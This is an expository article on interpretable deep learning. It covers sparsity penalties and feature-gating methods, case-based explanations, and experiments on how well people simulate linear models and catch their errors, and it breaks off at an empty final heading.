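# Sparsity and case-based explanations as constraints for interpretable deep learning

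## What does it mean to constrain a neural network so that people can understand it?

Interpretable deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to build neural networks whose predictions people can follow and check. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's measurements, into a prediction by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a function of the sum. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to those answers. A large network has millions of weights or more, and nobody can tell from them why the network classified a given photograph as a sparrow.

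A network's features are the quantities it uses. Some are inputs, such as age or blood pressure, and the network computes the rest. In image networks, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects. The network learns these features during training, without an engineer designing them. For a given input, the values of all the features in a layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space called the network's latent space. Two photographs that are close together in this space have similar feature values, whether or not they look similar to a person.

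Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction. A constraint also requires the model to take a certain form, and two common constraints are sparsity and case-based reasoning. A sparse model uses few non-zero elements, which may be inputs, weights, learned features or stored examples. A case-based model decides about a new input by comparing it with past examples. For example, a buyer who prices a flat by its floor area and number of bathrooms, ignoring the other twenty facts in the listing, uses a sparse rule. An estate agent who compares the flat with three similar ones that sold nearby, and adjusts for the differences, reasons from cases.

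### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when its own computation is the explanation. The buyer's rule qualifies because anyone who knows it can redo the sum. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterward, for a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. One familiar kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Another is a simpler model that imitates the original. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alternatives to post-hoc analysis, reports that it has long been the default for complex neural networks.

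*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on a simple imitation to explain a complex model when much is at stake. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, and there would be nothing left to explain. An imitation that only accompanies the original must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an imitation that matches the predictions can misrepresent how the original makes them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and lead a judge to believe wrongly that the original uses race. Such an imitation lacks faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation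 describes what the model computed.

This argument is strong against imitations but weaker against post-hoc explanation in general, because a true but partial report about a model is not an error. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without showing how the model works, and that the reasons people give for their own decisions may be of this kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also takes a milder position than Rudin, arguing that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training does not guarantee they will because it optimises only for prediction.

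A user who sees a case-based explanation, such as a row of similar photographs, cannot tell from the display whether the network used those examples to make its prediction. Lipton describes a method, which Caruana and co-workers suggested in 1999, of listing the training examples nearest to a new input in a trained network's latent space. This explanation is post-hoc unless the network computes its prediction by comparing the input with these examples, in which case they are part of the calculation.

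### The constraint as part of the objective

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints", so that people can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data. They write the search for such a model as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \;+\; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f), \quad \text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

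Here *f* is a candidate model and 𝓕 is the family of models to search, for instance all networks with a certain architecture. Each *z*ᵢ is one of *n* training examples, say a patient's measurements together with the diagnosis. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and the first term is the average loss over all the examples. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to follow, and the constant *C* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the average loss. The last part is a hard constraint, a condition the model must meet even if that increases the loss, such as using no more than five inputs.

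A decision tree, for example, is a chart of questions whose end points, the leaves, hold the predictions. Rudin and colleagues use the number of leaves as the penalty. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and *C* is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only when it corrects more than one prediction in a hundred. The tree can grow to any size when *C* is zero, while a very large *C* reduces it to a single leaf that gives every patient the same prediction.

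The formula doesn't specify the penalty or the constraint, and choosing them is most of the difficulty. Rudin and colleagues compare this to choosing a measure of accuracy, which also varies by field, and they expect designers to revise the choice after domain experts have looked at the first models. They concede that a solution may still not be interpretable enough to use. Five years later, in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) start from the same kind of constrained problem and call the formal conditions for "interpretable" an open question. They propose conditions that depend on a particular user's vocabulary and limited time to calculate.

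Barbiero and colleagues also distinguish two ways of imposing a constraint. A penalty in the loss encourages the desired property during training but does not guarantee it, whereas a constraint in the architecture holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For instance, if a network's last layer receives only similarities to stored examples, the network must base every prediction on those similarities. This guarantees the form of the calculation, but not that the similarities mean anything to a person.

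Lipton disputes the popular view that linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A weighted sum over a great many inputs fails that test, as does a very deep tree, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either. Each prediction from an enormous tree can still follow a fairly short path, so a person might follow every single prediction and never grasp the whole tree. The inputs matter too, because even a short sum is hard to understand when its terms are heavily engineered quantities with no plain meaning. If Lipton is right, and the point is hard to dispute, one can tell little about whether a person can follow a linear model or a tree without knowing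 its size and its inputs.

### Tabular and raw data

Rudin and colleagues expect the suitable constraint to depend on the data, mainly on whether a single entry means anything. Each column in tabular data, such as age or number of past strokes, means something on its own, while a single entry in raw data, such as a pixel or sound sample, means little. They also count text as raw data, which is more debatable, since a word means much more on its own than a pixel does.

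For a table, a short list of the columns a model uses is informative. A doctor can check those few values for typing errors and ask how the prediction would change if one of them were different. For a photograph, the same list would contain a handful of pixels, which hardly anyone would accept as an explanation. Rudin and colleagues therefore prefer image networks that reason from cases, or that keep concepts separate in their internal features, so that users have something to look at.

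For most tables of data, they want a model whose entire calculation a person can understand. For images they accept less and split the calculation in two. Even in a network that its designers call interpretable, perhaps nobody can follow the first part, which turns pixels into features. But a person can look at the picture and verify that the network has found, say, a wing bar, and can then follow the simple second part, which combines such findings into a prediction.

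The division between tabular and raw data is only a rule of thumb. Rudin and colleagues give past strokes and heart failure as examples of tabular data, but they list medical records as raw, presumably because a real record mixes codes, notes and repeated measurements. They recommend sparsity in the inputs for tabular data, but case-based reasoning for any type of data, which leaves open how to measure similarity sensibly for each type.

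### Why few features, and why examples

Both constraints are motivated by psychology. The motive for sparsity is the limit of working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. Rudin and colleagues put the limit at seven, plus or minus two, following Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller had noticed that people can sort single tones or line lengths into about seven categories and can repeat back lists of about seven items, though he suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence. List length is measured in "chunks", and a chunk is anything the person already knows as a whole. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, gives the example of the letters FBICIAUSA, which are three chunks to someone who knows the abbreviations and nine to someone who doesn't.

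Later estimates are mostly lower. Cowan puts the limit at about three when an adult must attend to all the items at once. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, however long the list was. Researchers still disagree about the limit. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compare the estimate of four with a rival tradition's estimate of six or seven, and attribute part of the difference to whether the attention used to carry out the task is counted.

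The exact figure probably matters less to a model designer than what these experiments measured. The participants recalled lists and judged tones rather than following a calculation. A person who reads a model from a page does not have to hold all of it in memory, and a familiar combination such as body mass index may count as one chunk even though it contains two measurements. The experiments give some reason to expect short models to be easier to understand, but they do not establish a threshold below which a model becomes understandable.

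The motive for case-based reasoning is that people seem to classify things by comparison. Rudin and colleagues give the example of an ornithologist, who looks for particular marks on a bird and compares them with those of known species. Psychologists first supposed that people learn definitions of categories. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* recounts how Rosch and colleagues showed in the 1970s that natural categories lack defining features and that their members are instead linked by family resemblance. Two theories followed. In prototype theory, people compare a new item with an abstract summary of the category, while in exemplar theory, they compare it with the individual members they remember. Machine learning has a counterpart to each, since some methods store a few representative examples (prototypes) and others search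 all the training examples for the nearest ones.

Whether the prototype or the exemplar theory is right may depend on the person. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* reports an experiment with 71 people in which the prototype model best fitted the answers of 41 and the exemplar model best fitted those of 14. Neither model fitted the answers of another 15 better than chance.

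These are reasons to try both constraints, but they do not show that either one works. People may still miss a model's mistakes when it has only three features, few enough to keep in mind. And although people reason from examples, they may see no similarity between a new case and the examples a network retrieves for it.

### What counts as understanding

Testing whether a constraint helps people understand a model requires something to measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. Researchers can instead change the number of features, or whether users see the weights, and record what people do. Their participants used a model that priced New York apartments. Participants first guessed what price the model would give each apartment. The closeness of that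 guess measures simulatability, how well a person can work out what the model will predict. Participants then saw the model's price and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. The model's price was far too high for a few unusual apartments. For those apartments, the gap between the model's price and a participant's estimate measures error detection, which is how well a person notices a wrong prediction, while accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance.

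Simulatability in this sense is looser than Lipton's, since a person can guess the model's output without following its steps. It also differs from accuracy at the task itself. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, counts participants as successful when they pick the same species as the model, even if both are wrong. A participant who names the bird correctly when the model is wrong therefore fails.

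People can predict a model's output without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves with a highlighted region and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. The class depended on whether the decisive stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. When the highlighting was exactly right, participants matched the AI on 69 per cent of test trials on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When only 70 per cent of the highlighting was in the right place, they matched it on 54 per cent. But even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern afterwards, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting, so people given flawed explanations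 could not rely on their own sense of understanding to warn them.

A third outcome is the quality of the decisions that people make with a model's help, and being able to predict the model's output does not ensure good decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggest that this is because people must study the explanation to predict the output, but can ignore it when making a decision. In their study, a simulated AI judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals exceeded a given level, with 75 per cent accuracy. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants preferred and trusted the similar meals when predicting the AI's answer, but the ingredient lists when judging the fat content themselves. Even in the second task, they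 recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

Stated preference and trust are the easiest outcomes to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, but they are the least reliable. In tests with text and tabular data, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them simulate the model. Nor is more trust always better. Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model may just as well produce distrust, which is the right result when the model is often wrong.

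## How can a model be limited to a few input features?

In a linear model, a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on predictions, so designers can limit the number of features by penalising nonzero weights. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, while the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. For weights of 3, −1 and 0, L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. Statisticians call a linear model trained with the L1 penalty the lasso.

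Readers of a model care about how many features it uses, but this count is hard to minimise. Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. Shrinking a weight from 0.4 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged, so the L0 penalty doesn't indicate which way to move the weight. Another option is to compare every subset of features, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Statisticians long thought the problem unsolvable beyond thirty-odd features, according to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017).

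The L1 sum does fall when a weight shrinks. The lasso's objective is also convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Standard software on a laptop fits the lasso to 500 observations of 100 features, at 100 penalty strengths, in less than a hundredth of a second.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has four orthonormal features (uncorrelated and on a common scale) and its loss is half the squared error. Without a penalty, training gives the least-squares weights 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Because the features are orthonormal, moving one weight from its least-squares value *b* to *β* adds ½(*β* − *b*)² to the loss, whatever the other weights are, so each weight can be worked out separately.

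With an L1 penalty of 0.5, the quantity to minimise is ½(*β* − *b*)² + 0.5|*β*|. Lowering the first weight from 3.0 reduces the penalty by 0.5 per unit, while the loss rises slowly at first and then faster. The total is smallest at 2.5, where the two rates are equal. Every weight moves 0.5 towards zero, and a weight that starts within 0.5 of zero stops at zero.

With an L0 penalty of 0.5 per feature, keeping a feature adds 0.5 to the penalty, and dropping it adds ½*b*² to the loss. A feature that stays in the model keeps its full weight, since shrinking the weight would increase the loss without reducing the penalty.

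| Least-squares weight | Loss added by dropping the feature | Weight with L1 penalty of 0.5 | Weight with L0 penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.50 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

*Fast Best Subset Selection* (Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2018) derives the general cut-off for an L0 penalty of λ, which is √(2λ), or 1 here. The two penalties happen to select the same features in this example, but the L1 penalty would shrink a weight of 0.8 to 0.3, while the L0 penalty would set it to zero. The L1 penalty also distorts the relative sizes of the weights, reducing the second from 40 to 28 per cent of the first.

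Shrinkage can be useful because noise in a small sample can inflate weights. In simulations, Hastie and colleagues found that the lasso generally predicted better than best-subset selection when noise dominated, but worse when the signal was strong. They add that models of noisy observational data rarely explain half the variation in the outcome, and that a fifth may be more typical. The best method overall was a relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to choose the features and then undoes some or all of the shrinkage. In the example, undoing all of it would restore the weights to 3.0 and 1.2.

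Exact L0 solutions are now practical for many linear models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) uses branch and bound, a search that fixes some features as in or out and calculates a lower bound on the loss for any choice of the remaining features. If this bound is no better than the loss of the best model found so far, the search discards the whole branch. The program runs many branches at once on a graphics processor. It took 37 minutes to find the best 45 of 89,989 features for a logistic model (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and certify that no other choice was better. Problems with fewer features can take longer. A simulated problem with only 500 features, all strongly correlated, took 72 minutes and 3.76 million steps.

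### Removing inputs from a neural network

In a neural network, an input has a separate weight for every unit in the first hidden layer. If that layer has 300 units, the input is disconnected only when all 300 weights are zero. An L1 penalty on single weights can leave zeros scattered across the layer without disconnecting any input. A group penalty treats the weights leaving one input as a block and penalises the block's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights in a block then reach zero only together.

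Ordinary gradient descent handles L1 and group penalties badly because their pull does not weaken as the weights approach zero, so a step of fixed size jumps past zero and the next step jumps back. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-feature problem in which gradient descent fails to reach the correct weights, which are both zero. Engineers often delete small weights after training, but then which features remain depends partly on an arbitrary threshold.

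LassoNet, a method by Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, avoids the threshold by giving each input a direct connection to the output alongside its connections to the hidden layer. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta, W} \; L(\theta, W) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \;\text{ for all } j, k$$

where *L* is the average loss, *θ*ⱼ is the direct weight of input *j*, and *W*ⱼₖ is its weight into hidden unit *k*. If the direct weight is zero, the constraint makes all the hidden weights zero too, so an L1 penalty on the direct weights alone controls which inputs the network uses. The constant *M* sets how far the network may depart from a linear model. At zero only the lasso remains, while at the default of 10 even a small direct weight allows sizeable hidden ones. After each gradient step, a further calculation shrinks the direct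 and hidden weights together and sets some of them exactly to zero.

Training starts with all the inputs and gradually raises λ until none is left, which produces a series of smaller and smaller models. Lemhadri and colleagues tested this by adding 13 columns of random noise to a table of house prices with 13 real features. Test error was lowest for the model with 13 features, 12 of which were real. On smartphone sensor data, a network retrained on 50 of the 561 features recognised people's activities with 84.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.3 per cent using all of them. Accuracy fell more on recordings of spoken letters, from 95.3 per cent with 617 features to 88.5 per cent with 50.

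Another approach places a gate on each input, a number between 0 and 1 by which the network multiplies the input. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* defines the gate as

$$z_j = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_j + \varepsilon_j))$$

where training adjusts *μ*ⱼ and *ε*ⱼ is fresh random noise at each step. The penalty is the expected number of open gates. This approximates the L0 count, but it changes smoothly with *μ*ⱼ, because a small change in *μ*ⱼ makes the gate slightly more or less likely to be open. The noise also gives a feature a second chance, since a gate that has closed too early can open again. After training, the noise is switched off and each gate stays at a fixed value.

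*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) tests the method on a problem in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Neither input is informative alone, so a linear method such as the lasso cannot detect them. Among the methods tested, only gated networks and ensembles of decision trees reliably ranked the two inputs above the noise inputs. On breast cancer records, a gated network used 2 of 221 features and ranked patients by survival slightly better than a similar network that used them all. Its concordance was 0.633 against 0.612, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

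D-Gating, a method from Kolb and colleagues, needs no noise. In its simplest version, each weight is stored as a product of two factors, and training penalises half the sum of their squares. A weight of 4 stored as 4 × 1 has a penalty of 8.5, but stored as 2 × 2 it has a penalty of 4. The lowest penalty always equals the size of the weight, so this smooth penalty on the factors has the same minima as an L1 penalty on the weight. To remove whole inputs, the method makes all the weights leaving an input share one factor. Using three or four factors brings the penalty closer to a count of the inputs used. On six data sets, the versions with three or four factors beat LassoNet at almost every number of features, though the two-factor version often did worse.

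### Few inputs do not make a simple calculation

Even when only a few input gates are open, the layers after the gates can be as opaque as those of any other network. Kolb and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units for these comparisons. Closing input gates leaves all 30,000 weights between those layers in place, too many for anyone to follow by hand.

The limit guarantees that no other column can change the prediction, so users do not need to collect the rest. With two inputs, the whole model can be drawn as a map, with one input on each axis and the prediction as the colour. With five inputs, no single picture can show the whole model, and the effect of one input may depend on the other four.

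Making the calculation simple requires a further constraint. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds the outputs, so a reader can plot each input's effect as a curve. Kolb and colleagues apply their gates to such a model to remove whole curves. However, a sum of separate curves cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs together, as in the yes-or-no problem above. Medical scoring systems simplify the calculation further by adding a few whole-number points. Designers can also apply sparsity to learned features, either in the final layer of an image network or by using sparse autoencoders inside a language model.

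### Few features overall, or few for each case

LassoNet and ordinary stochastic gates select the same features for every case, which is called global sparsity in the inputs. *GRAFT* (2026), a model of survival times, uses the same gates for all patients to learn which features matter in the population rather than for one person.

With per-case sparsity, a model uses few inputs for each case, but the inputs may differ between cases. A hospital model might use five measurements for each patient but sixty across all patients, so a doctor would have five values to check for one patient, while an auditor of the whole model would have sixty. In *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025), a gating network calculates the gates for each row of the table from that row. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) makes the gates depend on designated context variables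 instead.

Per-case gates also weaken the guarantee that only the selected features affect the prediction. A gating network that reads the whole row can let a feature influence the result even when that feature's own gate is closed. For example, if the network opens the gate on blood pressure only for smokers, smoking affects the prediction without appearing in the list of selected inputs. Restricting the gating network's inputs to known context variables reduces this problem, provided that the user sees those variables too.

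A short explanation of a dense model can look like an explanation of a sparse one, but the model still uses all its inputs. Suppose a model adds up 103 contributions and approves a loan if the total is positive. The three largest in magnitude are +0.9, +0.7 and −0.5, which add up to +1.1, and the other hundred are −0.02 each, which add up to −2.0. The total is −0.9, so the model rejects the application, even though an explanation listing only the top three would suggest approval. Such an explanation can also hide errors in the data, because it would not reveal a mistake in a variable it leaves out. Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending, could require more than 130 variables, and that typing errors in them affect the results.

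Some short statements about dense models are still exact. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, give the example of an applicant whose lack of credit history outweighs everything in their favour. Their Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features needed to account for a decision, found by replacing some of a person's values with those of a reference case, and it is 1 for this applicant. They found that many models without global sparsity have low values, and they also train models to lower them, which makes the measure a constraint. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that a person subject to a decision does not care about variables that did not contribute to it. That is reasonable for the applicant, but a regulator looking for unfair treatment across thousands of applicants needs to know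 every feature the model can use. Choosing a different reference case may also change which feature explains the decision.

### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a table records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, and a linear model needs the two coefficients to sum to 2.5 once both columns are on the same scale. The L1 penalty is the same whether the model puts 2.5 on kilograms, 2.5 on pounds or 1.25 on each. The L0 penalty rules out the even split but does not favour either column. With near-duplicates, such as waist circumference and body mass index, chance variation in the sample can determine which one the model keeps, and a model fitted to next year's patients might keep the other. A reader who sees only the finished model may conclude that the missing feature is irrelevant, when it is only redundant given the one that was kept.

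*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* reports a test in which 5 features determined the outcome, 15 more were random combinations of those 5, and 480 were noise. Stochastic gates selected exactly the 5 original features over a wide range of penalty strengths. This is a success in the test, but the 15 rejected combinations also carried information about the outcome, unlike the 480 noise features. In real data, people seldom know which features are the original ones.

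Solving the L0 problem exactly can still leave the ambiguity, because the best subset may be only trivially better than the next. Liu and Lodi therefore adapt their search to collect the Rashomon set, which contains every subset whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the minimum. Their program discards a branch only if it cannot contain such a subset. If waist circumference appears in half of these subsets and body mass index in the other half, the reader can see that one substitutes for the other. If the full set is too large to list, the program keeps only a fixed number of the best subsets.

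Their method covers linear and logistic models but not neural networks. For a neural network, a practical check is to train it again on slightly different data and compare which features are selected. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Definitions, Methods, and Applications*, advise against interpreting the weights of a sparse model if small changes in the data alter which features it selects. Another remedy is the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the L1 penalty. Two weights of 1.25 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2.5, so the model keeps both duplicates and divides the weight between them. The reader then sees both are related to the outcome, but has a longer list to read.

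## Do people understand a model better when it uses fewer features?

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether models with fewer features are easier to understand, although the limits of working memory suggest that they should be. In the largest set of experiments, people predicted a model's output best when it had two features and they could see its weights. But they did not make better decisions with that model, and seeing the weights made them worse at correcting a large mistake.

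### Two features or eight

In their New York apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. One linear model used only the size and number of bathrooms, while the other used all eight facts. Some participants saw the model's weights (the clear condition), and others saw only which features the model used (the black-box condition).

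The predictions of the two-feature model follow from a short formula:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The two-feature model prices a 540-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $630,000. The eight-feature model used the same two weights and constant, plus six more weights. The researchers then chose apartments to which both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Every group therefore saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

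The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed its price for each new apartment before seeing it. The first ten were ordinary apartments, with these average results:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error in own estimate of the sale price |
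|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column measures simulatability. Cutting the features from eight to two halved people's error when the weights were shown, but reduced it by only about a seventh when they were hidden. Showing the weights helped only the people with two features. Among those with eight, people who saw the weights guessed worse than people who didn't.

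The arithmetic probably explains part of this, since most people can do two multiplications in their heads but not eight. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which offset that feature's overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or taken it for a mistake, since an extra room shouldn't normally make an apartment cheaper.

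The second column shows how closely people followed the model. They did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more closely than the eight-feature black box, although the researchers had expected them to. People would have done better to follow the model, since its average error on these apartments was under $200,000, lower than that of any group of participants. People with a model did much better than people without one, but the four presentations differed by at most $16,000 in the last column, or about 1 per cent of the average price. Making the model much easier to simulate therefore did not visibly improve people's own estimates.

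Participants with the clear two-feature model said they were more confident in its predictions than participants with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this confidence. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and with prices cut to a tenth, in case Manhattan prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The difference in confidence disappeared, while the main results held. The average error in guessing the model's predicted price was $12,000 for the clear two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others.

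An estimate close to the model's price does not prove that the model influenced it, because the person may already have had a similar price in mind. In the third experiment, 1,000 people therefore estimated the price both before and after seeing the model's prediction. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's price as a share of the gap between that price and their first estimate. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for both clear models, 0.60 for the eight-feature black box and 0.55 for the two-feature black box.

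The planned comparison between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box again showed no significant difference. But in the paper's statistical tables, which pool the two-feature and eight-feature models, people moved further towards the clear models than towards the black boxes. The number of features had no significant effect. Seeing the weights may therefore persuade people a little, although in the first experiment, people who saw them stayed slightly further from the model's price on ordinary apartments.

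### An apartment with three bathrooms

A weight of $350,000 per bathroom works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but it should fail for a small apartment with many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see this from the weights, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet to exploit the flaw. The formula gives $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, less $260,000, for a total of $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The invented apartment had no sale price, but the researchers were confident that the prediction was far too high. They always showed this apartment last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

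People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its wrong price than people with a black box, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem more easily. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). People with the clear two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost as high as the model's prediction. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. All four groups gave higher estimates than people who had no model.

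The second experiment gave the same result at the lower prices. A further test used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000 but which the models priced at more than $1 million. People with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, and seeing the weights made the errors larger still. But the groups' estimates did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's price, so this apartment is weaker evidence than the one with three bathrooms.

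In the first experiment, the harm came from showing the weights. The number of features made no significant difference for the three-bathroom apartment in that experiment (p = 0.29), but it did in the second (p = 0.045) and third (p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not consider this effect strong, and they used only the two-feature model in their fourth experiment. At the least, having only two features did not protect people from over-reliance.

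### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

In the third experiment, people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment equally well whether or not they saw the weights. The procedure differed from the first two experiments in two ways. Participants looked at and priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and when they gave their final estimate, the screen showed their earlier estimate instead of their guess of the model's prediction.

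Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people who could calculate the model's prediction arrived at about $1.5 million, and that number was on the screen while they estimated the real price. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the prediction they guessed, and then had in view, was lower and more sensible. On this account, people missed the error because they were good at simulating the model.

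A small side experiment shows how readily people pick up a simple formula. For each apartment in turn, participants estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price than other participants' were, so they were no longer an independent check on the model.

The other explanation is information overload. The weights may distract people from noticing the apartment's three bathrooms. The fourth experiment tested this with 800 people, who no longer had to guess the model's price and so could not anchor on their own guess. Half of them saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The experiment also included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

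| Apartment | Model's price | Weights shown, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights shown, warning | Weights hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

People who saw the weights but got no warning again stayed closer to the wrong price, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole cause. When people were warned, seeing the weights made no significant difference for either apartment. The warning also lowered the estimates of people who had a black box, which suggests that many of them had not noticed the layout either.

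These results fit the idea that people were not paying attention to the apartment, but overload is a doubtful explanation. Eight weights should overload people more than two, yet in the first experiment the group whose estimates were closest to the wrong price saw only two. People may instead treat a visible formula as a justification for the price. They can check that the sum is right, and may take correct arithmetic as a sign of a sensible valuation. A warning would help in either case. The experiments recorded people's estimates but not their reasoning, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

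Based on their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a system could flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the weights until a user wants to see them. The fourth experiment directly supports flagging unusual cases. The third gives some support to asking for the user's estimate first, though it changed several things at once. None of the experiments let participants choose when to see the weights.

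Visible weights can still help people find mistakes, since the researchers found the flaw by reading them. An analyst who examines a model before anyone uses it has time to ask whether $350,000 is a reasonable price for a bathroom. The experiments tested members of the public rather than estate agents, and these participants had little reason to ask because they were pricing a dozen apartments for a flat fee of $2.50.

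Sparse models make this kind of error detection especially important, because their users often know things that the model leaves out. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after a story in which a model predicts well whether a person will go to the cinema each week, but anyone who learns that the person has a broken leg should ignore the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the practical example of a screening model for sleep apnoea that uses five yes-or-no features, while the doctor also has the patient's records, an interview and 28 further features. The five-feature model is safe only if the doctor uses this extra information when it matters. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the number of bedrooms on their screen, but most people made too little use of it.

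### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

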